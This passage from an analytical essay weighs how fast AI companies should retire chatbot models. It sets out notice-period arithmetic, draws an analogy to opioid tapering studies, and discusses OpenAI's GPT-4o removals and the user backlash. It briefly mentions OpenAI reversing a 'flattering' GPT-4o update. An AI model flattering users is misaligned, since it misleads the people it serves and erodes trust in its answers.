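A longer notice period exposes people to the old model's faults for longer, but abrupt removal may push some of them to something worse. In both formulas below, "extra incidents" means serious incidents beyond the number the new model would cause, and a user-day is one person using a model for one day.

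*cost of notice = users × days of notice × extra incidents per user-day on the old model*

*cost of haste = people pushed to a substitute × days they stay there × extra incidents per user-day on the substitute*

Suppose 100,000 people use the old model, and it causes one extra serious incident per million user-days. Over a 90-day notice period, that makes 9 million user-days and 9 extra incidents. If the company instead removes the model overnight, suppose 5,000 people move to a substitute that causes ten extra incidents per million user-days. If they stay for 180 days, that makes 900,000 user-days and also 9 extra incidents. With these invented numbers, immediate removal causes fewer extra incidents than 90 days' notice only if fewer than 5% of users move to the substitute.

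The break-even point holds only if notice would keep all 5,000 people from leaving. If 3,000 of them would leave anyway, 90 days' notice prevents only 3.6 incidents and still allows 9. The company should then give no more than about 36 days' notice, and only if that shorter period would keep the same 2,000 people. But people often move to the new model before the deadline. If the number of people using the old model falls steadily from 100,000 to zero over the 90 days, notice allows only about 4.5 incidents.

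The worse the fault, the less notice a company can justify. If the old model causes ten extra incidents per million user-days instead of one, nine days' notice leads to as many extra incidents as 90 days did at the lower rate. When a company announces a distant end date for a model that helps with cyberattacks, criminals also learn how long they have left to use it.

How long people have had a version also affects how fast a company can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, before many people could have come to depend on the update. Removing GPT-4o itself that August, after more than a year, caused an uproar. Naito compares these disputes with earlier ones and argues that the backlash grows with users' attachment and with how hard the change is to reverse. A company that finds a serious fault in a week-old version can probably withdraw it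 at once with little risk of driving people away.

Nobody has measured any of the rates in the example for a real model. The arithmetic shows what a company would need to know, and why a fixed notice period can't suit every retirement.

### Patients taken off opioids

Doctors face a similar choice with patients on long-term opioid prescriptions. They can stop the prescription at once or taper it, lowering the dose in steps. The best-known evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow patients' records without choosing their treatment.

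*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) used insurance records of 113,618 American adults who had spent a year on a stable, fairly high opioid dose. It counted a patient as tapered if the average daily dose then fell by at least 15%. After a taper, there were 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients per year, compared with 5.5 without one. For mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and severe depression, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Both were more common when doses were cut faster. For each extra 10 percentage points that a patient's dose fell in the steepest month, visits for overdose or withdrawal were 9% more common and mental health crises 18% more common.

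People who had taken opioids longest seemed to be at the greatest risk when they stopped. In *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose or suicide deaths in US veterans* (2020), Oliva and colleagues studied about 1.4 million patients of the American veterans' health service. Stopping was associated with 1.7 times the risk of death from overdose or suicide among people treated for a month or less, and 6.8 times the risk among those treated for more than 400 days.

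These comparisons may exaggerate the harm of stopping. A doctor may cut the dose quickly because a patient shows signs of addiction or worsening depression, and such a patient was already more likely to overdose. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records.

Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this problem in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. They left out patients whose records showed signs of opioid misuse and analysed the rest as if they were in a clinical trial. Over 11 months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an overdose or a suicidal event, compared with 1.10% of those who tapered and 1.28% of those who stopped abruptly. The difference between stopping abruptly and staying on the same dose could be due to chance. The studies counted different events, so their results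 aren't directly comparable, but we would expect smaller gaps here if high-risk patients explained part of the earlier findings.

The evidence therefore moderately supports withdrawing slowly, mainly when people have depended on something for years. It also suggests that slow withdrawal has its own risks, since tapered patients did slightly worse than those whose dose stayed the same.

A model's notice period also differs from a taper. Users keep full access until the last day and then have none, so notice gives them time to prepare but doesn't reduce their use. A daily limit on messages to the old model that shrinks over several weeks would be closer to a taper. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, American guidelines from 2022 suggest cutting the dose by about 10% a month or more slowly. Losing a chatbot causes no physical withdrawal, so there is no reason to think the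 same pace would suit one.

### The two removals of GPT-4o compared

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025, then gave 15 days' warning before removing it again in February 2026. In the posts that Wu collected, which cover both removals, protest peaked at the second, even though one might expect notice to calm people.

Much else had changed by the second removal, so this doesn't show that notice fails. OpenAI gave in within days of the first removal, but the second was final. By February the campaign had a name, a petition and six months of practice. The announcement also gave people a date to organise around, so some of the extra posts may have come from people using the two weeks' notice to try to change OpenAI's mind. The people who still chose GPT-4o after newer models had been available for six months were probably its most devoted users.

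The number of posts is also a poor measure of harm. A person who writes fifty angry posts and then settles for GPT-5.2 is harmed less than one who quietly moves to a worse chatbot. To judge whether the notice helped, OpenAI would need to know how many people left after each removal, where they went, and whether more of them showed signs of crisis.

*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* argues that the two-week period added to the harm, because OpenAI had encouraged people to build their work and emotional support around GPT-4o over many months, and two weeks was too little time to replace either. The complaint is reasonable for someone with a complicated creative project, but for someone who wants only GPT-4o, a longer period would just have delayed the loss.

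### Making the change easier

An overlap period lets people try the new model while they still have the old one. Microsoft tries to offer business customers about 90 days of overlap, and Naito recommends a short overlap for all users, with gradual rollouts and clear dates. ChatGPT's paying users had about six months of overlap after August 2025, but ChatGPT was also switching people automatically, so it is unclear how many moved because they had tried both models.

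Companies also have to decide what happens to old conversations. When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, it continues that model's conversations on a newer one. A programmer halfway through a project will probably welcome this, but someone who thought of GPT-4o as a companion may open a familiar chat and find the replies unfamiliar. The company could instead keep the old chat as a record and ask before continuing it with another model. Letting people export their history makes it easier for them to rebuild the old companion on a less careful service, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold their own words from them.

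A developer can address users' complaints directly by giving a safer model the old model's tone. OpenAI tried this before retiring GPT-4o, but the replacements kept changing. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, three days before retiring GPT-4o, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to make its tone "more measured and grounded". On 11 March, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, the first model it had reshaped in response to the protests.

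Programmers had a similar experience. OpenAI had recommended the chat version of GPT-5.1 to those losing access in February to a GPT-4o alias that pointed to changing versions of the model. It shut the recommended version down in July, so anyone who took the advice had to adapt twice in about five months. A company that wants people to settle on a safer model could promise to keep that model's tone steady for a while, which would cost less than keeping the old one running.

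Dependent users may need more than a good replacement, since some people reacted worse to disruptions of their AI companions when they got little help. A company could explain beforehand what will change, avoid switching models in the middle of a painful conversation, and tell people where to find human support. Naito suggests using general patterns, such as heavy daily use or repeated returns to a model after its retirement notice, to see where attachment is strong without reading private conversations. Programmers and novelists on a deadline would also fit these patterns, so an offer of help should be easy to decline.
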